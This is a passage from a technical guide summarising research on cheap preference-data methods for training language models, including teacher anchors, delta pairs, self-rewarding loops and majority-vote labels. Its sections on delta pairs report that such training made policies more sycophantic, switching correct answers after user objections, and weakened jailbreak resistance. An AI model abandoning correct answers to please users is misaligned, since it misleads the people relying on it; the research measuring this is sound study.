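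The first pass doesn't need a very strong model. GPT-4o mini began 2.6 to 5.6 points below GPT-4o, but the gap almost disappeared once people had labelled 10% of the pairs. An open-weight annotator could probably do the first pass too. Its labels for the 60,000 pairs priced earlier would cost about $160, and human labels on 6% of those pairs would cost $3,600 at a dollar each.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) adds costlier reasoning as a middle option for labelling products in online shopping. Its router estimates which cases a model can answer directly, which need that reasoning and which should go to a person, so the operator can set a budget for human review. The labels follow written rules, which makes them easier to check than preferences, but the same three-way split would suit a team with both a cheap annotator and a reasoning one.

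### One good answer per prompt

*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the stronger model, or teacher, to write answers instead of judging them. The policy is first fine-tuned to imitate the teacher's answers. For each new prompt, the teacher then writes one answer, called the anchor, and the policy writes several. The fine-tuned policy scores its own answers without sending them to the teacher, using the anchor as a good example to compare them with.

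In the best-performing version, each answer gets a weight

$$w_k \propto \sigma(\gamma r_k)\, e^{r_k/\tau}$$

where $r_k$ is the answer's score minus the anchor's own score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ set how sharply the weights favour high scores. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau = 1.2$, three answers that score 0, 1 and 2 points below the anchor get about 78%, 18% and 4% of the weight. Training moves the policy's relative probabilities for the three answers towards those shares. A simpler version turns the ranking into preference pairs for DPO.

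The method needs one teacher call per prompt, however many answers the policy generates. 60,000 anchors would cost about $510 at the frontier prices assumed earlier and UltraFeedback's average lengths, compared with $1,800 for judging one pair per prompt in both orders.

Kou and colleagues tested two text models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on creative writing and mathematics. A large Qwen model judged their answers against GPT-4o's. After correction for length, the best version won 6 to 25 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned policy it started from. However, the anchor explains only part of this gain. When they used the same anchors with a standard reinforcement learning method, two of the eight results were worse than before training. A policy that scored its own answers without an anchor came close to the DPO version and beat it in two of the eight cases. Kou and colleagues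 also say the method is better than having the teacher judge the answers, but their main comparison doesn't include that baseline.

"On-premise" describes where the training happens. The teacher still receives every prompt, so the method protects confidential prompts only if the teacher is an open-weight model running on the team's own machines. The method also trains directly on the teacher's answers, so a ban on training competing models applies to it at least as clearly as to labels. It is therefore mainly useful for saving money when the team already has permission.

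### Languages and specialist fields

An annotator model can score well on average and still judge badly in one language, such as Swahili. PPE Preference, one of the benchmarks that Liang and colleagues used, combines people's choices in more than 121 languages. Fluent speakers therefore need to judge a sample from the actual task. If the model agrees with them on about 70% of 300 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 5 points either way, small enough to detect a serious problem.

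*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses another check that a team can copy on a smaller scale. Twenty reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from a policy, which tests whether the models that score highest on the benchmark also pick the best answers.

In medicine, a small number of expert labels can bring a model closer to specialists' judgement. *GEM* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) compared training methods with few labelled pairs and measured agreement with medical experts on 500 examples. Fine-tuning alone reached 65.3%, DPO 70.1%, and reinforcement learning with a reward model 72.5%. The paper's own method reached 78.2%. It has the model write several chains of reasoning for each question and favours those that consider alternatives at a few key steps but end in a confident answer.

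With 500 examples, the lead of 5.7 points over the next-best method is only just larger than chance could explain. The approach is also risky in medicine, because a model can be confident and wrong. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method with a general annotator such as GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether it would beat using one.

For a specialist field, the routing method is probably the best use of a small budget, because experts' time is the main cost. A team can also show the annotator similar pairs that experts have already judged. In the Skywork experiments, such examples raised the average score of the reward model trained on the language models' labels by 0.9 points. But Lee and colleagues found that eight worked examples lowered agreement, so a team should first test this on its own data.

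### Whether an open-weight annotator ends the dependence

Many open-weight models were trained partly on the outputs of closed ones, as disputes over distillation made clear. Using a downloaded model as the annotator removes the need for access to a closed model, but its judgement may still come partly from one, along with biases such as a preference for long answers.

Human labels may also depend on strong models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured how much different kinds of human checking improved their reward model's average score. Checking by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people had guidelines written by a language model, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and frontier models. Labels from language models alone added 0.1. The most useful human labels therefore relied partly on strong models, although search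 engines probably account for some of the gain.

Switching between open annotators may not add much variety. Of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data, so two of them could easily share a bias and give the same wrong answer. A team that wants a second opinion should check where each annotator's base model and labels came from.

An open-weight annotator keeps working indefinitely but doesn't improve, so a policy that catches up with it will need a better annotator. If the next generation of open models again learns from closed ones, access to those closed models will still limit how good the replacement can be.

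## Building preference pairs without an annotator

Every substitute described so far still requires comparing the two answers in a pair. A team can skip that step if it already knows which answer is likely to be better. For example, it can have a larger and a smaller model answer each prompt and mark the larger model's answer as chosen. This is called a delta pair, after the difference (delta) in quality between the two answers.

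### A 3B model over a 1.5B model

In July 2025, Geng and colleagues replaced the Tülu 3 preference data with delta pairs. They kept its prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. Generating these answers took about 6% as much computation as generating the originals. They then trained Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on the pairs with DPO. The table includes two other pairs of small models.

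| Model | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 |
| 8B policy before preference training | 57.2 |
| Policy after Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Policy after Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Policy after Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Policy after the Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The policy gained 6 points from answers that were, on average, no better than its own. Fine-tuning a model to imitate such answers usually makes it worse. In another test, Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

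The size rule is sometimes wrong because a small model can write the better answer. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule's on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, which was no overall gain over training on the rule's labels.

To find out how large the quality gap must be, Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models between 0.5B and 72B. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The policy's results improved as the gap between the two models' average scores grew to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers also stopped helping much once they were about as good as the policy's own.

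Training on two pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse. In both cases, even the rejected answers came from a model much stronger than the policy, and the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good answers.

### Why two weak models can teach a stronger one

Geng and colleagues prove that this can work for logistic regression, a much simpler model that answers yes or no. Each model is a list of $d$ weights, which defines a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and a true direction $\theta^*$ determines the correct answers. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and $\theta^*$, falling from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°.

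A student model trains to prefer the answers of a teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a less accurate teacher $\theta_r$. An input on which the teachers agree has no effect, because the chosen and rejected answers are identical. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of a model's angle to $\theta^*$. This is positive whenever $\theta_c$ is the more accurate teacher, even if the student is better than both. The subtraction also cancels any errors the teachers share. The errors they don't share remain in $v$ and push the student sideways. Training starts to help if

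$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_v \rangle$$

- $\alpha_0$ is the cosine of the student's angle to $\theta^*$.
- $u_0$ is the part of the student's direction at right angles to $\theta^*$, in other words its errors.
- $u_v$ is the part of $v$ at right angles to $\theta^*$, the teachers' remaining errors.
- $\langle u_0, u_v \rangle$ measures how far those two sets of errors point the same way.

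The right-hand side is large only if the teachers' remaining errors resemble the student's. That rarely happens by chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

The gain can be tiny, though. With those accuracies, if the three models' errors are uncorrelated, the student can reach only about 80.2%, and further training makes it worse. If the two teachers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, more of them cancel and the student can reach about 81.6%. This is an argument for taking both teachers from the same family and for not training too long.

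The argument assumes that the remaining errors are random. But language models also have habits, such as a particular way of laying out a solution, that bias thousands of pairs in the same direction. Geng and colleagues showed how strongly DPO can amplify such a habit. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 6 bold headings per answer. After training on pairs whose chosen answers had three headings and whose rejected answers had two, it wrote 81, turning almost every word into a heading. They present this as evidence that a policy can go far beyond its training data, which is useful for improving correctness but can also exaggerate unwanted formatting habits.

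### When the policy learns the style instead

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (October 2026) reported much worse results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The preference data for OLMo2-1B contains answers from many models, ranked by a language model. They kept its prompts and replaced the answers with delta pairs, using five different pairs of models in turn. Training on the original data raised the model's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, from 38.75. Training on the delta pairs changed it by −0.14 points on average, with results between −0.88 and +0.67.

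Six other policies, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better when trained on the original data than on delta pairs, in which the preferred answer comes from Qwen3 4B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Three of the six did worse after training on the delta pairs than before it.

Curci and colleagues blame features of style that give away which model wrote an answer. Take any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has it, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected answer has it. Someone who could see nothing except this feature would guess that the answer with the list is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both or neither had a list. Their accuracy would be

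$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

Now let $p_c$ be the share of all chosen answers with the feature and $p_r$ the share of all rejected ones. Pairs in which both answers have it add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so $a - b = p_c - p_r$. If the feature is more common in rejected answers, the guesser simply bets the other way. This gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

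Curci and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the two models write independently of each other, but it holds without that assumption.

Suppose 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers contain a list. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If the models write independently, only the chosen answer has a list in 56% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has one in 6%. In the remaining 38%, both answers or neither have a list, so guessing is right half the time, which adds 19% to the 56% and again gives 75%. DPO can therefore rank 75% of pairs correctly by teaching the model to write lists, regardless of the answers' content.

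Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't shrink the gap, and averaging across prompt types can hide it. For example, the chosen model might use lists in 80% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its chat answers, while the rejected model uses them in 30% and 80%. With equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts, both models use lists in 55% of all answers. Guessing the chosen answer from list use is then 50% accurate overall, but 75% accurate within each prompt type, and a policy can easily distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

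When many models write the answers, a model that often uses lists supplies the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others, so the difference in list use between chosen and rejected answers mostly averages out. A difference remains if a feature correlates with quality, for example if better models generally write longer answers.

Some of these gaps were large. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, while the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of the original data. Answers from pairs of OLMo 2 models barely differed in length, but their formatting could still reveal which model wrote them. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the formatting of answers to school mathematics problems, such as boxed results and bullet points. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

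They didn't remove these features and train again, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect. They did test using more writers, sorting nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drawing each chosen answer from a higher tier than the rejected one. This improved the average for three of four policies. Gemma 2 2B gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82, but the original data had given it 3.83. Variety seems to recover part of the loss, and the lack of an annotator probably accounts for much of the rest.

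### Why the two studies disagree

The four benchmarks used for OLMo2-1B test instruction-following, truthfulness and two kinds of mathematics. Geng and colleagues used versions of all four, and their policy gained about 9 points on average on these, so the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of models to write the answers explains part of this result. OLMo2-1B solved 52% of the school mathematics problems before preference training. In three of the five pairs, the rejected answers came from a model that solved more, either the finished version of OLMo2-1B (67%) or Gemma 2 9B (80%). These three pairs lowered the average, much as preferring Qwen 72B's answers over Qwen 14B's had done for Geng and colleagues. The other two pairs used Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected answers and raised the average by about half a point. That is still far below 4.80, and three of the four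 other policies tested with all five pairs did better with the OLMo writers.

Length may also have contributed. In Geng and colleagues' data, the rejected answers averaged 777 tokens and the chosen ones 709, possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit. Learning to avoid this repetition doesn't harm a policy. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that reached the limit, and with their Qwen and Gemma pairs, a policy could reliably resemble the chosen answer by writing more.

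The two Qwen3 models can make good pairs for another policy. Olmo 3's developers paired preferred responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, one of the five model pairings that Curci and colleagues tried, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo policy gained almost 6 points in the comparison described earlier. So the policy and the training settings must matter as well. When Curci and colleagues trained on delta pairs, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often damaged their policies badly, and a tenth of that rate frequently worked best. The lower rate avoids the damage but also limits how much the policy can learn.

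The clear successes all involve Allen Institute models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that had just finished supervised fine-tuning: Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 7B. Geng and colleagues raised OLMo 2 7B's score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its own preference data. On finished chat models, Geng and colleagues gained only 0.4 to 1.2 points, close to what Curci and colleagues found. The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, and neither gives much reason to expect large gains from delta pairs on a model that has already had extensive preference training.

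### Picking up the larger model's faults

A policy trained on delta pairs can learn anything that separates the two writers. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models give to an answer $y$. If someone shows you two answers, one from each model, the probability that the chosen model wrote $y_1$ is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

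This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\ln(p_C/p_R)$ as the score. The reward that best explains delta labels therefore measures how much more likely the larger model is than the smaller one to write a given answer. Correctness raises that score if the larger model is correct more often, but so does any fault that the larger model has more often.

Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) is one example. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.6 on three jailbreak tests, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 71.1. When Geng and colleagues trained a policy on data from this pair, its score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts that the two datasets share probably caused part of the drop.

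Sycophantic agreement is another. A model shows it when it switches from a correct answer to a wrong one because the user objects. In August 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traced this fault through the training of Olmo 3 7B. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, and followed each with objections such as "Are you sure?" The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

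| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Olmo 3's full preference data | 32% |
| Its delta pairs only | 35–38% |
| Its GPT-labelled pairs only | 21% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 21% |
| Delta pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

For the delta pairs, the paper reports that Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, gave way 14% of the time, and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6% of the time. The trained policy gave way more often than either model, just as Llama wrote far more headings than any of its training examples contained.

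Reversing the labels does not solve the problem. It also cut the policy's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58% to 39%, partly because many answers became too long to finish within the limit.

Across 15 pairs of models used to write the preferred and rejected answers, the log ratio of the two models' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the policy's rate. The larger model isn't always more sycophantic. OLMo 2 32B gave way 27% of the time, compared with 46% for OLMo 2 7B. A policy trained to prefer the 32B model's answers over the 7B model's stayed at 12%.

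The researchers could not trace the sycophancy to individual pairs. Only 4% of Olmo 3's preference data consists of conversations with several turns, and a user corrects a fact in just 11 examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible made no difference, and training on 75,000 randomly chosen delta pairs was enough to produce the whole effect. Six other losses that compare chosen with rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, so changing the loss is unlikely to help.

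The test covers only factual questions with single-letter answers. It also understates how easily the user could sway the model before preference training. At that stage, the fine-tuned model adopted a wrong answer 97.5% of the time when the user named a particular wrong option.

### How Olmo 3 mixed delta pairs with labelled ones

Olmo 3's preference data for its ordinary chat model contains 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. For the labelled pairs, GPT-4.1 compared answers from a pool of 23 open models. As described earlier, the pool included weak models, and the developers favoured the worst answer as the rejected one. The two conversations in each multi-turn pair differ only in the last answer, and the developers again chose the stronger model's version.

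The developers mixed the two kinds because each improved different benchmarks, and the combination did better than either alone. As they added more pairs, scores on different tasks peaked at different points and then fell, so they tuned the size of the dataset. Adding more programming prompts even lowered the programming scores, presumably because the two answers to those prompts didn't differ in the right way.

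Mixing the two halves still produced a sycophancy rate of 32%, closer to the delta half's rate than to the labelled half's 21%. The labelled half also encourages some sycophancy, because an annotator that picks the best answers will often pick those of large, sycophantic models. The difference between the methods was clearer on Tülu 3. Training on its official preference data, which uses GPT-4o's labels, lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. Training on the same prompts, but with Qwen3 32B's answers preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's, raised it to 27%.

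For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, the developers used only delta pairs. Few open models wrote out their reasoning at the time, so there was no large pool of answers for an annotator to rank.

### Contrasting prompts and damaged answers

A single model can write both answers if developers give it different instructions. For the question about dense bread, they might tell the model to give specific, practical advice in one answer and to be vague in the other. They delete these instructions before training, so the policy is given only the question and the two answers. The altered prompts in the Tülu 3 data work similarly, producing rejected answers that may be well written but don't follow the original prompt.

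Because one model writes both answers, most of its habits appear equally in both. The instructions can still introduce unintended differences, for example if a model told to be vague also writes less. They may also fail to produce the intended contrast. In the sycophancy research, the fine-tuned Olmo model received various instructions meant to make it give way to users. Telling it to yield to social pressure raised its sycophancy rate from 22.6% to 38.6%, but telling it that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points. Developers therefore need to check a sample of the answers before relying on the labels.

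Deliberately corrupting a good answer gives developers more control. They introduce a single error, for example by changing a number in a calculation or replacing "let the dough double in size" with "bake the dough as soon as you have shaped it". The two answers then match in length and formatting, and the label is certain to be right as long as the original answer was.

However, the policy learns only about the kinds of damage that developers thought of. If it would never have told anyone to skip the rising time, it gains little from the example. Geng and colleagues suggest corrupting answers or having people lightly edit weak ones as future work, but they tested neither.

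### When to use each kind of pair

Delta pairs are a good first choice for a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters that has just finished supervised fine-tuning, if the aim is to improve mathematics, instruction-following and general question answering. The chosen answers should be roughly as good as the policy's own or better, and the rejected ones clearly worse. The licences of the models that generate the answers still matter, because the policy trains on their output. Qwen 2.5 3B, for instance, is licensed for non-commercial research, while the licences of the Qwen3 models used for Olmo 3 permit commercial use.

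Two quick checks can catch many problems before training. First, the team can test how well a simple classifier picks out the chosen answers from length and formatting alone, separately for each type of prompt. If it does much better than guessing, the team should add more writers. Second, the team can test both writers for faults that matter in the finished product, such as sycophancy or vulnerability to jailbreaks. If the larger model does worse on these tests, the team needs a different pair. During training, the team should try low learning rates and stop early if benchmark scores begin to fall.

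If the team can afford some labels, mixing labelled pairs with delta pairs, as Olmo 3 does, is safer than using delta pairs alone. Labelling half of a 60,000-pair dataset would cost about $900 with the frontier annotator priced earlier, or $81 with the open-weight one. Public datasets can supply the labelled half for free. For a very small policy or a finished chat model, the results of Curci and colleagues suggest using labelled data from many writers.

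Contrasting prompts suit behaviour that is easy to describe and check, such as tone or keeping to a format. Corruption suits specific errors that the policy actually makes, especially in mathematics and code, where a program can confirm that the corrupted answer is wrong. Either method could also supply pairs to counteract a fault that delta pairs introduce. For example, the preferred answer could politely stand by a correct fact while the rejected one backs down.

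If a team's policy is already as good as any model it can use, the policy can write the chosen answers itself. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs in which it wrote the chosen answers and Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels. The gain is small, and the pairs don't show the policy which of its own answers are better, because the rejected answers come from a weaker model.

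## Letting the model label its own answers

Even when developers have no stronger model to use, a policy's answers to the same prompt differ in quality. Preference training only needs a way to tell the better answers from the worse, and in self-labelling the policy does this itself. The idea is plausible because Lee and colleagues found that, for summaries, an annotator the same size as the policy worked about as well as a much larger one. But their annotator was frozen, whereas in self-labelling every update to the policy also changes the annotator, so its judgement can improve or get worse during training.

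### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave the method its name and its usual form. One round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model reads each answer with a scoring guide, writes a short justification and gives a score. It scores each answer several times, and the developers take the average.
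3. For each prompt, the answer with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If the two averages are equal, the prompt drops out.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO.
5. The updated policy takes over both roles, and the next round starts.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a question about dense bread and scores each one three times, giving averages of 4.33, 4, 3.67 and 2.33. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair, and the other two go unused. No provider charges for these judgements, but they take compute. The policy makes twelve per prompt, while an outside annotator needs two to compare one pair in both orders.

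Yuan and colleagues used those numbers with Meta's Llama 2 70B. Before the first round, they fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model wrote the reasons and scores in the scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those that put answers in the same order as human rankings. The table shows the results, including win rates against GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

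| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (% won) | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 9.9 | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| One round of self-labelling | 15.4 | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Two rounds of self-labelling | 20.4 | 81.7% | 2,552 |

In early 2024 this put the model ahead of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4. But its answers also more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, as the judge, may have favoured longer answers. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and also preferred the later versions. People like long answers too, however, so length may still explain the preference. Scores for mathematics, code and reasoning rose less than those for writing and the humanities, and accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 35.5% to 31.9%.

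The model's agreement with human rankings rose by 3 points over the two rounds, although neither round contained examples of scoring. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows a scoring guide better. The human-ranked scoring examples had a much larger effect, raising agreement by 13.6 points from 65.1% before self-labelling began. The wording of the guide mattered even more. The usual guide awards one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. With a guide that described five levels of quality instead, agreement was 26.6%, presumably because the model gave many answers the same score.

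The loop also used two outside models, neither of which supplied preference labels. Llama 2-Chat, a finished chat model, wrote the new prompts. Claude 2 compared successive versions of the policy so that the researchers could decide when to stop each round. A team without an outside evaluator would need another way to choose the stopping point.

### Training the judgement as well

The original loop trains the model only on its answers, and any improvement in its judgement is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. DPO then trains the model on pairs of judgements as well as pairs of answers.

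This takes a lot of computation. In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer eleven times, for a total of 385,000 judgements. For each prompt, it then takes the answer whose scores varied most and compares that answer's judgements in pairs, in both orders. Eleven judgements form 55 pairs, so this can add 110 comparisons per prompt. A rating system like the one used in chess turns the results into a ranking, and the highest- and lowest-rated judgements form the training pair.

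The method also counters the growth in answer length. It treats answers that score close to the highest as equally good and chooses the shortest of them. It rejects the longest of the answers that score close to the lowest.

The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, won 22.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons after correcting for length. Fine-tuning on the human-ranked scoring examples from the original study raised this to 25.5%. From there, four rounds of the basic loop with length control raised it to 35.5%, a gain of about 10 points. Four rounds of the full method, which adds judgement training, reached 39.4%, about 4 points more.

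It is less clear that the model became a better judge. On 170 pairs of answers with reliable GPT-4 verdicts, it agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time at the start and 57.4% after four rounds, a difference that could easily be chance. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last. When the model compared two judgements that gave different scores, it also became biased towards the one with the higher score, preferring it 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. After those two rounds, the researchers stopped training the model's judgements and trained only its answers.

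Self-labels can still work better than labels from a poor outside annotator. The policy won 27.9% of comparisons with its own labels, but only 24.6% when the researchers used a public 34-billion-parameter reward model to choose the pairs in the first round. They suspect that the reward model favoured long answers.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer. The model writes several possible next steps, judges them, and trains on a better and a worse step.

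### Scores from the model's own probabilities

Smaller models often can't follow a scoring guide well enough to label answers. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, found that models of about 7 billion parameters got worse in the very first round when they trained on their own written scores. They therefore took the scores from the model's probabilities:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

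Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the model before any training. This is DPO's implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, so an answer scores well if training has already made it more likely.

Such scores can be unreliable, and the remedy in *CREAM* is to check them against the previous version of the policy. Both versions rank the same answers, and $C$ is the share of answer pairs that they put in the same order. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the versions agree on eight, $C$ is 0.8. The loss then mixes each label with its opposite:

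$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

If $C$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO. If $C$ is 0.5, the loss gives equal weight to both orderings of the answers, and training moves the policy towards preferring neither. The method averages $C$ over all prompts, so it weakens the preference signal equally for every pair in a round of training, whether or not the pair's label is doubtful.

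Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 3,400 human-written examples and then ran two rounds of self-labelling. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks covering science, common sense and arithmetic. The prompts came mostly from the benchmarks' training sets, without the answers.

| Training after fine-tuning | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 49.4 |
| Plain self-labelling | 80.7 | 40.1 |
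| Mixed labels, with $C$ set by hand | 81.3 | 50.0 |
| Mixed labels, with $C$ measured (*CREAM*) | 83.4 | 50.5 |
| Outside reward model, helped by correct answers | 82.1 | 59.4 |

Llama 3 did slightly better with its own labels than with outside ones. Llama 2 lost 9 points under plain self-labelling. Mixing the labels prevented that loss but raised Llama 2's score by only about a point, while outside labels raised it by 10. A weak model thus benefits far more from an outside annotator than from a better way of using its own labels.

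Under plain self-labelling, successive versions of Llama 3 agreed on only 39% of answer pairs after the first round, less than the 50% that random rankings would produce. *CREAM* raised agreement to 73%, and to 92% a round later. However, two versions of one model can easily make the same mistake, and the rankings still matched the correct order in at most about 70% of pairs.

A score can also come from human demonstrations, meaning example answers for the model to imitate. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations. They then score each new answer by how much more likely the fine-tuned model is to write it than the pretrained one:

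$$\tilde r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy further in the same direction as fine-tuning did. The score has the same form as the one implied by delta pairs, with the fine-tuned model in place of the larger one and the pretrained model in place of the smaller. It should have the same weakness, because it rewards anything that fine-tuning made more common, including habits of style.

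The method needs no preference labels, but its demonstrations came from a collection of 326,000 examples. Training with it raised Mistral 7B's average over four benchmarks from 30.0 to 32.4. Most of the gain was in chat and instruction following, and the school mathematics score hardly changed (46.5% to 46.9%). Llama 3 8B's score for instruction following rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, but its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 25.7% to 18.3% when it reasoned before answering.

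The method that Zhao and colleagues tested in medicine also scores a model's reasoning by the model's own confidence, but it starts from human preferences. With 3,000 human-labelled pairs from general conversations, it averaged 75.7% accuracy in predicting preferences across three test sets, compared with 64.4% for DPO.

### Letting the answers vote

If a question has a short final answer, the model can solve it several times and treat the most common answer as correct, without having to judge its solutions. The idea is that mistakes rarely lead to the same answer, because there are many ways to go wrong.

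Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, turn these votes into preference pairs. The policy writes eight solutions. One that reaches the most common answer becomes the chosen solution, and one that reaches the least common answer becomes the rejected one. At least half the votes must go to the winner, and each pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

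where $V$ is the number of votes for a solution's answer and $k$ is the number of solutions. If five solutions give 42, two give 40 and one gives 36, a solution with 42 beats the one with 36, and the pair's weight is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5.

The results were strong on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the accuracy of base Llama 3 8B when it writes one solution per problem.

| Source of the training signal | Accuracy after two rounds |
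|---|---|
| None | 41.2% |
| Outside reward model | 50.1% |
| Imitating solutions with the majority answer | 56.7% |
| Preference pairs from votes | 63.9% |
| Preference pairs from correct answers | 64.3% |

Votes were almost as useful as the correct answers. Gains were smaller on harder competition problems, where accuracy rose from 14.5% to 19.7%. The method still needed some correct answers, because the researchers used held-out solved problems to set the voting threshold and choose which version of the policy to keep.

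Votes can also serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. *TTRL* (2025) gives a solution a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise, and trains directly on the unlabelled problems the model has to solve.

When a model labels its own answers by majority vote, extra votes help only if it already tends towards the right answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors from unlucky sampling, which more votes reduce, from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong, which more votes make worse. If a question has two possible answers and each solution is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time with 15 votes and 98% with 101. If each solution is right 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 21% with 15 votes to 2% with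 101. Wang and colleagues note that one generally can't tell from the votes alone which case applies, because a large majority looks equally convincing in both.

### Developers with no stronger model to use

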